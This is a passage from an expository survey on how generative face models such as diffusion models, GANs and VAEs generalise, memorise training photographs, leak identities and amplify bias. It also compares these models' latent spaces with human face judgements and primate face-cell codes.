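Even a clean edit shows only that a channel is enough to change a feature, not that the channel is necessary for producing it. To test this, one could hold the smile channel at its average value, generate thousands of faces and count the smiles. If there were as many as before, the network must have other ways of producing them. Wu and colleagues raised and lowered channels on individual faces but did not run this test.

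## Changing the training photographs

Editing a code or a channel shows what a trained generator can do, but not how much this depends on its particular training photographs. An edit that adds a smile to many faces might work because the generator has a general representation of smiles, or because it has stored enough smiles to suit most faces. Training the same kind of network on different photographs helps to distinguish these explanations. The generated faces should differ if the network stores its photographs, but hardly change if it has learned what faces look like in general.

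### Two models with no photographs in common

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) ran this test with diffusion models in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They reduced CelebA portraits to 80 by 80 pixels, removed near-duplicates, and drew pairs of sets with no photographs in common, ranging from one photograph per set to 100,000. They trained one model on each set, then generated images from both models in each pair, starting from the same noise.

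With 1 to 100 photographs in its training set, each of the two models reproduced pictures from that set almost exactly. With 1,000, each generated face resembled a training photograph but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly the same face, which did not resemble the photographs in either set. At that size, the models also removed noise from new photographs as effectively as from their training photographs.

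Storing the training photographs does not easily explain this result. Each network has about 7.6 million weights, while 100,000 photographs contain 640 million pixels. More importantly, two networks that had stored different photographs would not be expected to produce the same new face. But CelebA has about 20 pictures of each celebrity, and two sets of 100,000 use nearly the whole collection, so most celebrities had pictures in both sets unless the researchers divided it by person. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the networks did not memorize particular photographs than that they did not memorize particular people.

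The two models also don't always agree. In one published example, they diverged about halfway through denoising and ended with different faces. Agreement measures only how little the result depends on the choice of photographs, so two models with the same architecture could agree and both be wrong.

For any distribution of photographs there is exactly one best denoiser, which outputs the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind a noisy one. Two well-trained models should both approach it, which would explain why the models agree on which noise gives which face. This agreement does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which says that photographs alone cannot determine the right code. The theorem concerns whether coordinates match attributes, and the models can agree without any coordinate of the noise standing for age or smiling.

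### Why 100,000 photographs are enough

The number of examples needed to learn an arbitrary distribution grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so 100,000 photographs should be far too few. Something about the network must narrow the possibilities. Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for it in the way the network treats a noisy picture $y$. Their networks have no additive constants, so the output is

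$$f(y) = \sum_k \lambda_k\,\langle y, e_k\rangle\, e_k$$

Each $e_k$ is a pattern of light and dark, $\langle y, e_k\rangle$ is the strength of that pattern in the noisy picture, and $\lambda_k$ is the share of it that the network keeps. If the clean picture contains the pattern with strength $s$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the ideal share is $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma = 1$, the network should keep 90% of a pattern of strength 3 and 8% of one of strength 0.3. Denoising works best when a few patterns make up most of the picture, because the network can then remove the rest.

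In the trained networks, these patterns were ripples that followed the contours of the face and filled its smooth areas. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call them *geometry-adaptive harmonic bases* and argue that the networks tend to use them whatever pictures they are trained on. To test this, they trained a network on discs that varied in only five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size, brightness, and background brightness. An ideal denoiser would keep five patterns, but the network also kept some unnecessary ripples. They then shuffled the pixels of 100,000 faces, all in the same way. Shuffling destroys no information, so an ideal denoiser would do just as well, but the network did much worse.

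The ability to generalise from photographs therefore seems to depend on how well the network fits pictures made of edges and smooth areas. A network can fit such pictures without representing age or smiling. This fit may not be the whole explanation. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence for it in U-Nets, but diffusion transformers, a newer design, do not appear to favour the same ripples.

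### When copying begins

A sufficiently large diffusion model reaches its lowest training error by storing its training photographs. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, studied why this usually doesn't happen. They trained U-Nets on 128 to 32,768 CelebA faces, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels in greyscale, and generated 10,000 faces at various points in training. They counted a generated face as a copy if its pixel-by-pixel distance to the nearest training photograph was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. This catches near-exact copies but would miss the same person in a new pose.

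In a network with 4 million weights, picture quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs there were. The network began copying its training photographs after about 300 steps per photograph, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and 3 million for 10,000. A larger set therefore leaves a longer period in which the model produces good new faces. By these figures, there would be no such period with about 330 photographs or fewer. Wider networks reached both stages sooner.

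When Bonnaire and colleagues used every photograph at every step, copying still began later in proportion to the size of the set. The delay is therefore not only because each photograph comes up less often in a large set. The main experiments alone cannot rule out that explanation, because for all but the smallest sets, 300 steps per photograph means the same number of repetitions.

Their explanation is that the best denoiser for a limited set of photographs has a smooth part, which reflects faces in general, and a jagged part, which steers noisy pictures towards individual photographs. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and the jagged part takes longer to learn as the set grows. They confirmed this mathematically in a simpler network with fixed random weights in its first layer. The first phase of its training takes the same time for any number of examples, and the second phase,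 in which the network overfits, starts later in proportion to the number of examples.

*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) used the CelebA attributes to estimate how common each training face was. A model trained on 10,000 photographs copied common faces earlier than unusual ones, so a typical-looking generated face may be a copy of a training photograph rather than the product of abstraction. Copies eventually made up 29.2% of that model's pictures, compared with 98% for a model trained on 1,000 photographs.

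Whether a face model stores its training photographs or generalises from them depends on how many there are and when training stops. The same network can switch from one to the other during training, so evidence that it generalises at one point may not hold later.

### Traces of real people

A generator could avoid copying any photograph and still reproduce a person. In *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021) tested for this by trying to guess whose photographs a GAN was trained on. They trained StyleGAN on photographs of 30 to 880 people from VGGFace2, a face-recognition dataset. They also trained a classifier on other photographs to recognise 8,631 people, including those in StyleGAN's training set. Then they generated about 17,000 faces, used the classifier to name each one, and guessed that anyone named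 about 20 times or more was in StyleGAN's training set.

| People in training | Photographs | People flagged | Correctly flagged | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10,000 | 69 | 17 | 0.2 |
| 58 | 20,000 | 74 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 111 | 40,000 | 59 | 41 | 0.8 |
| 220 | 80,000 | 49 | 37 | 1.2 |
| 440 | 160,000 | 28 | 12 | 1.4 |
| 880 | 320,000 | 21 | 3 | 2.1 |

The attack worked well for up to 220 people and was close to guessing for 880. Part of this decline comes from the threshold. If a generator copied 880 people equally often, each would appear only about 20 times in 17,000 faces, and the attack would miss many of them. Even with a threshold of 2, though, the attack on 880 people was right only 12.5% of the time, compared with 10.2% for guessing.

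Each person had about 350 photographs in this experiment, which is very different from a dataset like FFHQ. But adding more people to the training set does not fully protect someone with so many photographs. When Webster and colleagues combined 80 people who had 300 photographs each with 2,000 people who had 20 each, the attack identified 18 of the 80, and 56% of its guesses were correct. The attack also became more accurate with longer training, even after StyleGAN's picture quality stopped improving at about 17,000 iterations.

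The generated faces often showed a training person with a different pose, expression or lighting from the nearest photograph. Identity in these faces fails the test of independence because it comes from a particular person in the training data. Pose and expression do better, since the generator could apparently vary them while keeping the person the same. But the 350 training photographs of each person may have already included most of these variations.

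Identity leakage also occurs with diffusion models. In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) examined six collections of artificial faces made with GANs, diffusion models or both. They used a face-recognition network to compare every generated face with every photograph in the generator's training set, then inspected the 1,500 closest pairs in each collection. All six collections contained faces that several observers unanimously recognised as people from the training photographs. One of the six was DCFace, whose makers had tried to remove generated faces that were too similar to real ones.

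The inspection was necessary because face-recognition scores alone were misleading. Some high-scoring pairs showed two different children, whose faces are hard for both networks and people to tell apart, and others contained no face at all. False matches also add up over many comparisons. If a threshold wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of strangers, comparing a new face with 70,000 photographs should give about 70 false matches.

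In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) used such a threshold and found matches for nearly every face in nine artificial collections, even when they searched photographs that the generators had never used. Results also varied greatly between recognition networks. For one collection, one network found matches in CelebA for 0.3% of the faces, and another found matches for 97.4%.

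A measure called *Scaled Overlap* averages the similarity scores of five networks. It gives the probability, as a percentage, that a generated face is more similar to its nearest real face than a randomly chosen real face is to its nearest face of another person. The expected score without leakage is 50. By this measure, CemiFace, SFace2 and IDNet leak identities, and the other six collections do not. Most generated faces draw on several people rather than one.

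The generators behind all three collections trained on CASIA-WebFace, in which some people have far more photographs than others. But they also received identity information directly, as identity labels for SFace2 and IDNet and as descriptions from a face-recognition network for CemiFace. Borsukiewicz and colleagues trace the leakage in CemiFace mainly to these descriptions. An unlabelled generator receives no identity information, so it may leak less than these results suggest.

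### Skewed training sets

If one group of people is rare in the training photographs, a generator might produce faces from that group in the same proportion or a smaller one. Experiments have given conflicting results about which happens.

For *Imperfect ImaGANation* (2020), Jain, Olmo and colleagues collected 17,245 headshots of engineering professors at American universities, most of whom were white men. They trained DCGAN and Progressive GAN three times each and generated 50 faces with each trained model. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the apparent gender and skin colour of the faces.

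In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained a version of StyleGAN2 on each of three sets of 12,000 photographs from FairFace, a dataset with labels for perceived race. Black people made up 80%, 50% and 20% of the three sets, and the rest were white. Workers then labeled 1,000 generated faces from each model. The researchers also studied a model trained on FFHQ, which by their estimate is 69% white and 4% Black.

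| Generator | Group | Share in training photographs | Share in generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | Feminine | 20% | 6.67% |
| DCGAN | Non-white | 24% | 1.33% |
| Progressive GAN | Non-white | 24% | 11.33% |
| StyleGAN2, FFHQ | Black | 4% | 4% |
| StyleGAN2, FFHQ, with truncation ($\psi = 0.5$) | Black | 4% | 0% |

The older generators amplified the imbalance, although Progressive GAN did not do so significantly for gender. StyleGAN2 reproduced the imbalance. In all three FairFace models, the training proportions fell within the margin of error of the generated ones.

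Either the design of the generator or the length of training may explain the difference. Jain and colleagues went through their photographs 50 times, while Maluleke and colleagues went through theirs about 2,000 times. A GAN may need longer to learn rare kinds of faces because the discriminator receives few examples of them. Jain and colleagues' baseline is also imprecise, because they estimated the share of non-white professors from only 50 photographs. The true figure could easily be from 12% to 36%. Even 12% is far above DCGAN's 1.33%, but it is close to Progressive GAN's 11.33%.

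The discriminator may also add a bias of its own. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) found that StyleGAN3's discriminator scores depended strongly on colour and brightness, and that the discriminator's biases did not simply mirror the training data. A generator learns only through its discriminator, so such a bias could affect which faces it produces.

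Truncation, which pulls codes towards the average face, had a clearer effect. It increased the larger group's share, whichever group that was. In the model trained on 80% Black faces, it raised the share of Black faces. A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a face belongs to the smaller group when a normally distributed score exceeds some threshold. For a group of 4%, the threshold is 1.75 standard deviations above average. Halving every deviation has the same effect as doubling the threshold to 3.5, which only about 0.02% of faces exceed. A group of 20% would shrink to about 5%, while two equal groups would stay equal.

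In Maluleke and colleagues' comparisons, people preferred faces truncated at $\psi = 0.5$ to untruncated ones 58.7% of the time. Ratings also depended on the racial makeup of the training photographs. The model trained on 80% Black faces produced none of the 25 highest-rated white faces and, after adjusting for the number of Black faces each model produced, 57% of the 25 highest-rated Black faces. People generally rated white faces higher, but they did so for real photographs too (55.2% of the time), so the generator may not be the cause.

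Matching the proportions of the training set, like matching its correlations, is weak evidence of abstraction, because a model that only stored the photographs would match them too. In a more relevant experiment, Jain and colleagues trained CycleGAN, which transforms one kind of picture into another, to make celebrities look like engineering professors. It added glasses, but it also lightened darker skin and made women's faces more masculine. The network had learned what professors in the dataset had in common, without separating an academic appearance from race and gender.

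### Withheld combinations

Several recent studies tested recombination directly by removing photographs with certain combinations of facial attributes from the training data, like the missing long-haired men in Karras and colleagues' example. The researchers in these studies trained their models with labels so that they could request a particular combination. The labels gave the models more information than an ordinary face generator gets.

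In *CoInD* (2025), researchers trained a diffusion model on CelebA without any smiling men and then requested smiling men. With an earlier method, Composed GLIDE, the Fréchet inception distance between the results and real photographs of smiling men was 61.21. Adding a training penalty that pushes attributes to act independently reduced the distance to 43.97 and raised a score for how well the faces matched the request from 2.51 to 8.63. However, when the researchers combined separate requests for "smiling" and "male", a method called LACE matched the request better than the penalty did (24.20 compared with 8.79), though its pictures were much less realistic.

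*Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) reports similar failures with blond hair and gender. When some combinations were missing from training, standard diffusion models got the gender wrong or blended the two attributes incorrectly. The paper attributes this to the training objective, which does nothing to make the model treat attributes as independent when data are limited. For example, if the training photographs include unsmiling men, unsmiling women and smiling women, but no smiling men, they fit equally well with smiling being a feature any face can have or one that only women have. The success of *CoInD*'s penalty suggests that the network can separate the attributes better than it does under ordinary training.

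*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) used three yes-or-no attributes, which give eight combinations. The researchers requested a combination that differed from every training combination in at least two attributes, then checked whether the real photograph most similar to each generated face had that combination. It did for 27% of the faces from a diffusion transformer and 21% from MaskGIT, which builds pictures from a fixed set of pieces. An additional training objective raised MaskGIT's figure to 31%. Guessing would give 12.5% if all eight combinations were equally common. The measure is rough, since a shared pose or background can also make two faces similar, but the models seem to have recombined the attributes only some of the time.

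Training on so few combinations may make these tests especially hard. In the study with three attributes, the requested combination and the three closest to it were missing, which left at most four of the eight. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that the number of distinct combinations in training matters more than the number of images. For coloured shapes, models trained on 10,000 images with 75% of the combinations produced every withheld one correctly. *CoInD* also kept 75% of the combinations, but that was only three of four. Recombination is harder in more complex pictures. In *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026), accuracy on withheld combinations fell quickly as researchers removed more combinations or used fewer images.

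Faces vary in many more ways than two or three labels describe, so real photographs may give a model more variety than these experiments suggest. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) introduces a broader test based on 14 CelebA attributes, with 51 combinations for training and 23 withheld. Researchers could test a generator trained without labels in a similar way by leaving smiling men out of its training photographs, finding a smile direction using only images of women, and applying it to images of men.

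### Cats and cars from a face generator

In 2019 Abdal and colleagues published Image2StyleGAN, an inversion method whose results show that a generator need not have a concept of everything it can reproduce. They used a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, a dataset of human portraits, and fitted codes in W+, where each layer has its own $w$. The generator could then reproduce cats, dogs and cars.

Finding a code that reproduces a car does not show that the network has learned the concept of a car. The code only has to give roughly the right pixels, and its 9,216 numbers can take many settings that never came up in training. When Abdal and colleagues interpolated between the codes of different kinds of object, outlines of a human face appeared in the intermediate pictures. They suspected that the early layers still made something like a face and that the later layers painted over it.

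If a generator reproduces a photograph of a man with an unusual beard, it may represent beards, or the fitting procedure may have assembled the right texture in the right place. Editing the reproduction is more informative. If a direction that changes beards, found on other faces, removes this beard and leaves a plausible chin, the generator probably produced it the way it ordinarily produces beards.

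Researchers can also compare how well a generator reproduces training photographs and new ones. Webster and colleagues describe earlier work on GLO, a method that trains a generator without a discriminator. GLO reproduced some training photographs exactly but could not reproduce new photographs of the same kind, which is a clear sign of storage. Typical GANs did not show this direct copying.

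## Comparing the models with human judgements of faces

A generator could produce convincing new faces and still organise them quite differently from how people do. Valentine proposed in 1991 that people also represent faces as points in a space of many dimensions. In this *face space*, similar faces lie close together and the average face lies at the centre. Typical faces cluster around the centre, while distinctive ones lie further out, where they have fewer neighbours to be confused with. This would explain why people recognise distinctive faces more easily, and why they often recognise a caricature more easily than an accurate portrait, since exaggerating a face's peculiarities moves it outwards.

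StyleGAN's W has an average face too, and raising $\psi$ above 1 moves a code outwards in much the same way. But a comparison between the two spaces can support three different claims, which are easy to confuse:

- The code contains the information that people use to judge a quality such as trustworthiness.
- The generator represents that quality as a unit.
- People rely on the same unit when they judge it.

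The claim about information is almost certain to be true of generated faces. People rate a generated face from the picture alone, and the generator computes that picture from the code, apart from the noise that places individual hairs. Finding that a simple weighted sum of the code predicts people's ratings is more informative, but it does not establish either of the other claims.

### Distances and axes

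In *Learning a face space for experiments on human identity*, Suchow, Peterson and Griffiths (2018) made an early attempt to learn a face space for psychological experiments. They trained a type of VAE on 3,353 portraits from Humanæ, an art project with nearly constant lighting and pose. Participants could hardly tell the model's small portraits (up to 64 by 64 pixels) from real ones.

Groups of ten people then searched the space for a face that fitted a description, such as "a young boy with red hair". In each round, random noise was added to one code to make a line-up of portraits. The participants ranked these by how well they fitted the description, and the next round began from a code shifted towards the highest-ranked ones. Ten rounds were enough to find suitable faces.

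This kind of search needs nearby codes to give similar faces, but the coordinates don't have to mean anything to people. The noise is equally strong in all directions, so the search would work just as well if someone rotated the whole space. Suchow and colleagues left open how closely their space matched people's own.

Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2022), in *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*, compared distances between faces in the Basel Face Model with human judgements. The model applies principal component analysis to 3D scans of 200 adults. Twenty-six people arranged 232 pairs of faces on a touchscreen by how different the two faces in each pair looked. Distance in the model predicted these judgements about as well as the best deep networks did. An S-shaped curve fitted the judgements slightly better than a straight line (0.86 compared with 0.82),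 because people were less sensitive to differences in distance when the faces were very similar or very dissimilar.

Good agreement on distances does not mean that the axes agree. In *Leveraging Computer Vision Face Representation to Understand Human Face Representation*, Ryali, Wang and Yu (2020) described 595 portraits by 70 principal components of face shape and texture, then adjusted the distances to fit 111,893 human ratings of similarity. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the descriptions of two faces, the predicted dissimilarity is

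$$(x_i - x_j)^\top M\,(x_i - x_j) + b$$

This resembles the metric that measures how much a step in latent space changes the picture, but here $M$ is fitted to people's judgements and is the same for every face. Fitting $M$ amounts to rotating the axes and then stretching or shrinking each one.

The fit raised the correlation with judgements of new pairs from 0.43 to 0.54. Eight of the new axes did nearly as well as all of them, and twelve did just as well. Differences in race and gender mattered most. A version of the model restricted to four dimensions that separate faces by race and gender kept 81% of the full model's correlation.

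The eight axes were much worse at predicting how happy, sad or angry a face looked. People apparently notice expressions that hardly affect their judgements of similarity, at least in portraits with neutral expressions. A generator could therefore match people's judgements of similarity well and still represent smiling differently from how people do.

### A million ratings of generated faces

*Deep models of superficial face judgments* (Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2022) collected ratings of 34 attributes for 1,004 faces, which were generated with a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ and screened for obvious faults. More than 4,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated faces for one attribute at a time, with a slider that ran, for example, from "not trustworthy" to "trustworthy". At least 30 people rated each face for each attribute, which made 1,020,000 ratings. Some attributes were visible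 qualities such as hair colour, while others were impressions, such as "smart", or depended entirely on the rater, such as "familiar".

Peterson and colleagues predicted the average rating of a face from its code $w$:

$$\hat y = b + a \cdot w$$

Each attribute has its own vector of 512 weights, $a$. With so many weights and only about 1,000 faces, an ordinary regression could easily fit chance patterns in the sample. The researchers therefore used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and tested each fit on faces left out of the fitting.

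For most attributes, the predictions explained between just over 50% and almost 80% of the variance in the ratings, or correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9. The exceptions were "typical", "familiar" and "gay". When Peterson and colleagues reduced the codes to their principal components, about ten components gave most of this accuracy, although some attributes benefited considerably from more. Ryali and colleagues found a similar number of axes, 8 to 12, but the two sets of dimensions are not necessarily the same.

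Disagreement between raters limits how accurate any prediction can be. To estimate this limit, Peterson and colleagues split each face's raters into two random halves and squared the correlation between the halves' average ratings. The model's predictions for "familiar" and "looks like you" came closest to their limits. The researchers concluded that these attributes are hard to predict because they depend on each rater's own experience, not because the model is poor.

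However, this method probably sets the limit too low. Each half has only about 15 raters, while the model predicts the average of all 30. For example, if the two halves correlate at 0.5, the estimated limit is 25% of the variance. A perfect model of the raters' shared impression could explain 67% of the variance in the full average. The underestimate is greatest for attributes on which raters disagree, so the small gap for "familiar" is weaker evidence than it seems.

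### Faces rated as Black

The gap between the model's accuracy and the estimated limit was especially large for ratings of how Black a face looked. Peterson and colleagues considered three explanations:

1. The generator may have produced too few Black faces. The distribution of the ratings gave some support to this.
2. There may have been too few raters from the group in question. But Black participants were the second-largest group, and the gap was smaller for some groups with even fewer raters.
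3. The mostly white raters may have had similar stereotypes of all minority groups. In that case, ratings for the different groups should have been strongly correlated, and they were not.

The researchers thought the choice of faces contributed more than the choice of raters, but they could not rule out a limitation in the generator's codes.

Truncation probably made the shortage worse. Peterson and colleagues set $\psi = 0.75$. By the same calculation as for $\psi = 0.5$, this would shrink a group of 4% to about 1%, or ten faces in 1,000, which is very few for fitting a regression.

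### From prediction to control

Adding a multiple of $a$ to a code should change the impression a face makes. Peterson and colleagues tested this in 20 experiments with 1,000 new participants. They edited 50 generated faces and 50 faces from photographs of real people to vary ten attributes. Each face appeared at three levels of the attribute being tested, half a standard deviation apart. Ratings rose with the level in every experiment except the one on the familiarity of real faces.

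This is stronger evidence of control than many of the tests of labelled directions provide, because people, rather than the kind of classifier that had supplied the labels, judged the edited faces. The edits also worked on many faces, including real ones, so the directions generalise well.

The experiments are weaker evidence that the generator represents each attribute as a unit. Making a face look more trustworthy changed its gaze, smile, shape and femininity. Making it look smarter sometimes added glasses. Trustworthiness in W therefore seems to be a combination of visible changes, as a youthful appearance is. Each participant rated only the attribute that the researchers were trying to change, so the experiments did not measure effects on other impressions.

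### Correlated impressions

Such side effects are likely, because many judgements of faces are correlated. Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021), in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces*, fitted a model to predict ratings of 183 portraits of white people with neutral expressions from the output of a face-recognition network. For other sets of faces, rated by other people, the average correlation between predictions and ratings was 0.55.

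But the models were not specific to the attributes they were fitted to. The model fitted to "feminine" also predicted how aggressive, competent, criminal and happy people thought a face looked. In one set of portraits, the model fitted to "trustworthy" predicted judgements of "feminine" and "criminal" better than judgements of "trustworthy". Keles and colleagues recommend checking whether a model also predicts correlated judgements before concluding that it has learned a particular one.

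The advice also applies to Peterson and colleagues' directions, although they used a generator instead of a recognition network. Their ratings for "happy" and "outgoing" correlated at 0.93, so each accounts for about 86% of the variance in the other, and a direction for "outgoing" could be mostly a direction for smiling. Ratings for "dominant" and "trustworthy" correlated at −0.81. Researchers can partly separate two such directions by projecting one out of the other, but only if they have measured both.

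### Impressions are not facts about people

All these models predict what viewers think of a face, not what the person is like. Most of the faces Peterson and colleagues used do not belong to real people, so there was no actual honesty or intelligence to measure. Peterson and colleagues describe such impressions of real people as generally inaccurate, even though viewers often agree on them. Keles and colleagues say that such ratings mainly reveal the viewers' biases and stereotypes.

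Directions called "trustworthy" and "criminal" therefore capture how trustworthy or criminal a face looks to a particular group of raters, here mostly white Americans. If a model correctly predicts that people will think a man looks like a criminal, that is not evidence that he has committed a crime. High accuracy may even be a sign that many people share a stereotype.

### A test on children's faces

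Thierry, Uddenberg and colleagues tested Peterson and colleagues' model on a narrower group of faces in *Capturing variability in children's faces* (2025). They generated 50,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and picked 500 of various ethnicities that looked like children. Then 585 adults judged the children's age, gender, ethnicity and expression. The table gives the correlations between these judgements and the model's predictions.

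| Judgement | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.32 |
| Happiness | 0.61 |
| Gender | 0.61 |
| Black | 0.63 |
| White | 0.78 |

Thierry and colleagues think the correlation for age is low because the faces cover a small range of ages. The model had learned from faces of all ages, while nearly all of these children looked between 3 and 10.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose predicted and perceived age correlate at 0.9 across all ages, and the model's errors are equally large at every age. The correlation would then drop to 0.32 in a group whose ages vary about a sixth as much. Ages spread evenly from 3 to 10 have a standard deviation of about two years, so the full population would need one of about 12 years, which is plausible. The model could therefore be good at telling children from adults but poor at telling a five-year-old from a seven-year-old.

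The other correlations suggest that the directions carry over fairly well to children's faces, unlike the GANSpace direction for wrinkles. But the faces came from the same kind of generator, and the original ratings already included some children. A different generator or photographs of real children would be a harder test.

### Attractiveness in separately trained models

If a direction reflects something general about faces, it should also appear in models trained on other photographs. In *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* (August 2026), López and Triesch tested this for attractiveness. They trained 12 VAEs without any ratings, three on each of four sets of photographs. They then encoded 597 neutral portraits from the Chicago Face Database that people had already rated for attractiveness. To remove average differences between groups, they compared each face only with others of the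 same ethnicity and gender.

Researchers began with the idea that people prefer things that are easy to perceive. A VAE offers a possible measure of ease in its training loss (distortion plus rate), which is low for a face that the model can reconstruct accurately from a code carrying little information. People tended to find such faces more attractive, and also tended to prefer faces with codes close to the average for their group.

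| Training photographs | Correlation of attractiveness with low cost | Correlation of attractiveness with closeness to the average code |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| FFHQ | 0.285 | 0.294 |
| UTKFace | 0.273 | 0.281 |
| FairFace | 0.249 | 0.294 |

The correlations with cost are consistent but weak, accounting for only 6 to 10% of the variance in attractiveness. They may also have a simpler explanation. VAEs tend to produce blurry pictures, so they should reconstruct smooth skin more accurately than wrinkles or blemishes, and people may like smooth skin for reasons unrelated to ease of perception. López and Triesch point out that their results are correlational, and they do not suggest that people minimise a VAE's cost.

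The models' directions for attractiveness agreed more closely. Because one VAE's space can be a rotated version of another's, López and Triesch first rotated the 12 sets of codes to align them as closely as possible, without using the ratings. They then fitted an attractiveness direction in each set. The average cosine between pairs of these directions was 0.83, where 1 means identical.

The aligned models place the same 597 faces in similar positions, so even meaningless scores give similar directions. When López and Triesch shuffled the ratings, the average cosine was still 0.63. The real ratings should be compared with this baseline, not with the cosine near 0 that is normal for unrelated directions in 128 dimensions. They give a higher average cosine than the baseline, but a physical measurement such as the distance between the eyes might too.

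The researchers also used the direction from one model in another to predict ratings of faces left out of the fit. Predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.53 within a single model and at 0.52 between models trained on different sets of photographs. Like the diffusion models that produced nearly the same faces after training on separate photographs, these VAEs seem to have learned an arrangement that depends little on the particular collection. The result is good evidence for independence from individual photographs, but it doesn't show that any of the models represents attractiveness as a unit, because the researchers used human ratings to find the direction.

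Closeness to the average does not explain most of what the direction predicts. Adding two measures of this closeness, one based on facial landmarks and one on the code, raised the correlation only to between 0.55 and 0.57.

Researchers have also used averageness to explain why people sometimes judge StyleGAN2 faces to be real more often than photographs. However, *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* cites newer evidence that closeness to the centre of face space does not reliably predict how real a generated face looks. Closeness to the centre seems to affect people's judgements, but less simply than the theory suggests.

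Social judgements showed a clearer difference between the models and people. Physical measurements of the faces predicted attractiveness and the VAEs' cost about equally well, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.50. Ratings such as "trustworthy" and "happy" predicted attractiveness with a correlation of 0.70, but cost with a correlation of only 0.26. Part of this difference is expected, because the same people rated attractiveness and the other social qualities. The difference could also mean that unlabelled photographs don't contain everything that affects people's judgements. López and Triesch add that average ratings hide differences in individual taste.

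### Whether people use the same features

Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a network that recognises pictures of horses by a watermark. It may agree with people on every picture without using the horse.

To look for shared features, the researchers used computer-generated faces whose 3D shape and surface texture they knew exactly. Fourteen people judged from memory how closely random faces resembled four of their colleagues. The researchers tried to predict these judgements with five networks, each trained for a different purpose. An autoencoder trained to redraw any face as seen from the front predicted them best.

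The better a network predicted people's ratings, the more its predictions overlapped with predictions based on the 3D shape of the faces. This suggests that the autoencoder and the participants relied on some of the same aspects of shape. But principal components of the raw pixels did almost as well, so this level of agreement doesn't require much abstraction.

Ordinary pairs of faces may be too easy a test, because faces that differ in shape usually also differ in colour and texture. Guo, Schütt and colleagues therefore constructed pairs for which models made conflicting predictions (*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, 2026). If one model predicts that pair A looks more alike than pair B, and another predicts the opposite, people's judgements can show which prediction is right.

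The study compared six networks with the same basic design but different training, using judgements from 864 people. Two were VAEs, one trained on photographs and the other on artificial faces. There were no significant differences between the six networks for random pairs of artificial faces seen from the front. The networks did differ on the constructed pairs, where the VAE trained on photographs was among the best.

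It did worse on realistic faces made with StyleGAN3, where networks trained to recognise people or objects in photographs did better. Across all the tests, the best three models were those two networks and one trained to recover the shape, texture, pose and lighting of artificial faces. Neither VAE was among them. Guo and colleagues suggest that a VAE has to record details of the image that people largely ignore, because its training rewards accurate pixels.

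None of the six networks predicted people's judgements as well as the consistency of those judgements would allow. The layer that predicted judgements best within a network also changed with the type of face, so no single layer matched the way people represent faces. These results count against the claim that people use the same units as a VAE, at least for realistic faces.

This study used StyleGAN3 only to generate pictures, so it did not test whether a GAN's latent space matches people's judgements. Researchers could test this with the same method by generating some pairs of faces that are close together in W but far apart in S, and others that are close together in S but far apart in W, then asking people which pairs look more alike.

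## Comparing the models with brain activity

People's judgements of faces result from many stages of processing, and a model could match the judgements without resembling any of those stages. Brain recordings allow a closer comparison, because researchers can check a model's units against neurons that respond to the same faces.

### Face patches and the axis code

Much of this research uses macaques. Their inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system, contains several small areas called *face patches*, where many neurons respond mainly to faces. According to *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, neurons in the rearmost patch respond to parts of a face, and those in the middle patches respond to whole faces at particular angles. In the anterior medial patch (AM), at the front, neurons are sensitive to a person's identity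 regardless of the angle.

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, found that each face cell follows a single axis of a face space. According to the Simons Foundation's *Face Recognition Relies on Surprisingly Simple Code* (2017), their space had 25 dimensions for shape, such as the distance between the eyes, and 25 for other aspects of appearance, such as skin tone. She, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, write the rule as

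$$r = c \cdot f + c_0$$

where $r$ is the cell's response, $f$ lists the features of the face, $c$ is the cell's preferred axis and $c_0$ is a constant. Researchers use the same kind of weighted sum to predict an attribute from a StyleGAN code.

The rule implies that very different faces can produce the same response in a cell. With two features and $c = (1, 2)$, the faces $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ both give a sum of 4. With 50 features, a face can change in 49 independent directions without changing the cell's response. Chang and Tsao confirmed this by constructing faces that looked drastically different but produced identical responses in single cells. A single cell therefore does not represent one particular person, but the cells together still determine the face. Scientific American's *How We Save Face* reports that 205 cells were enough to reconstruct the faces the monkeys were viewing.

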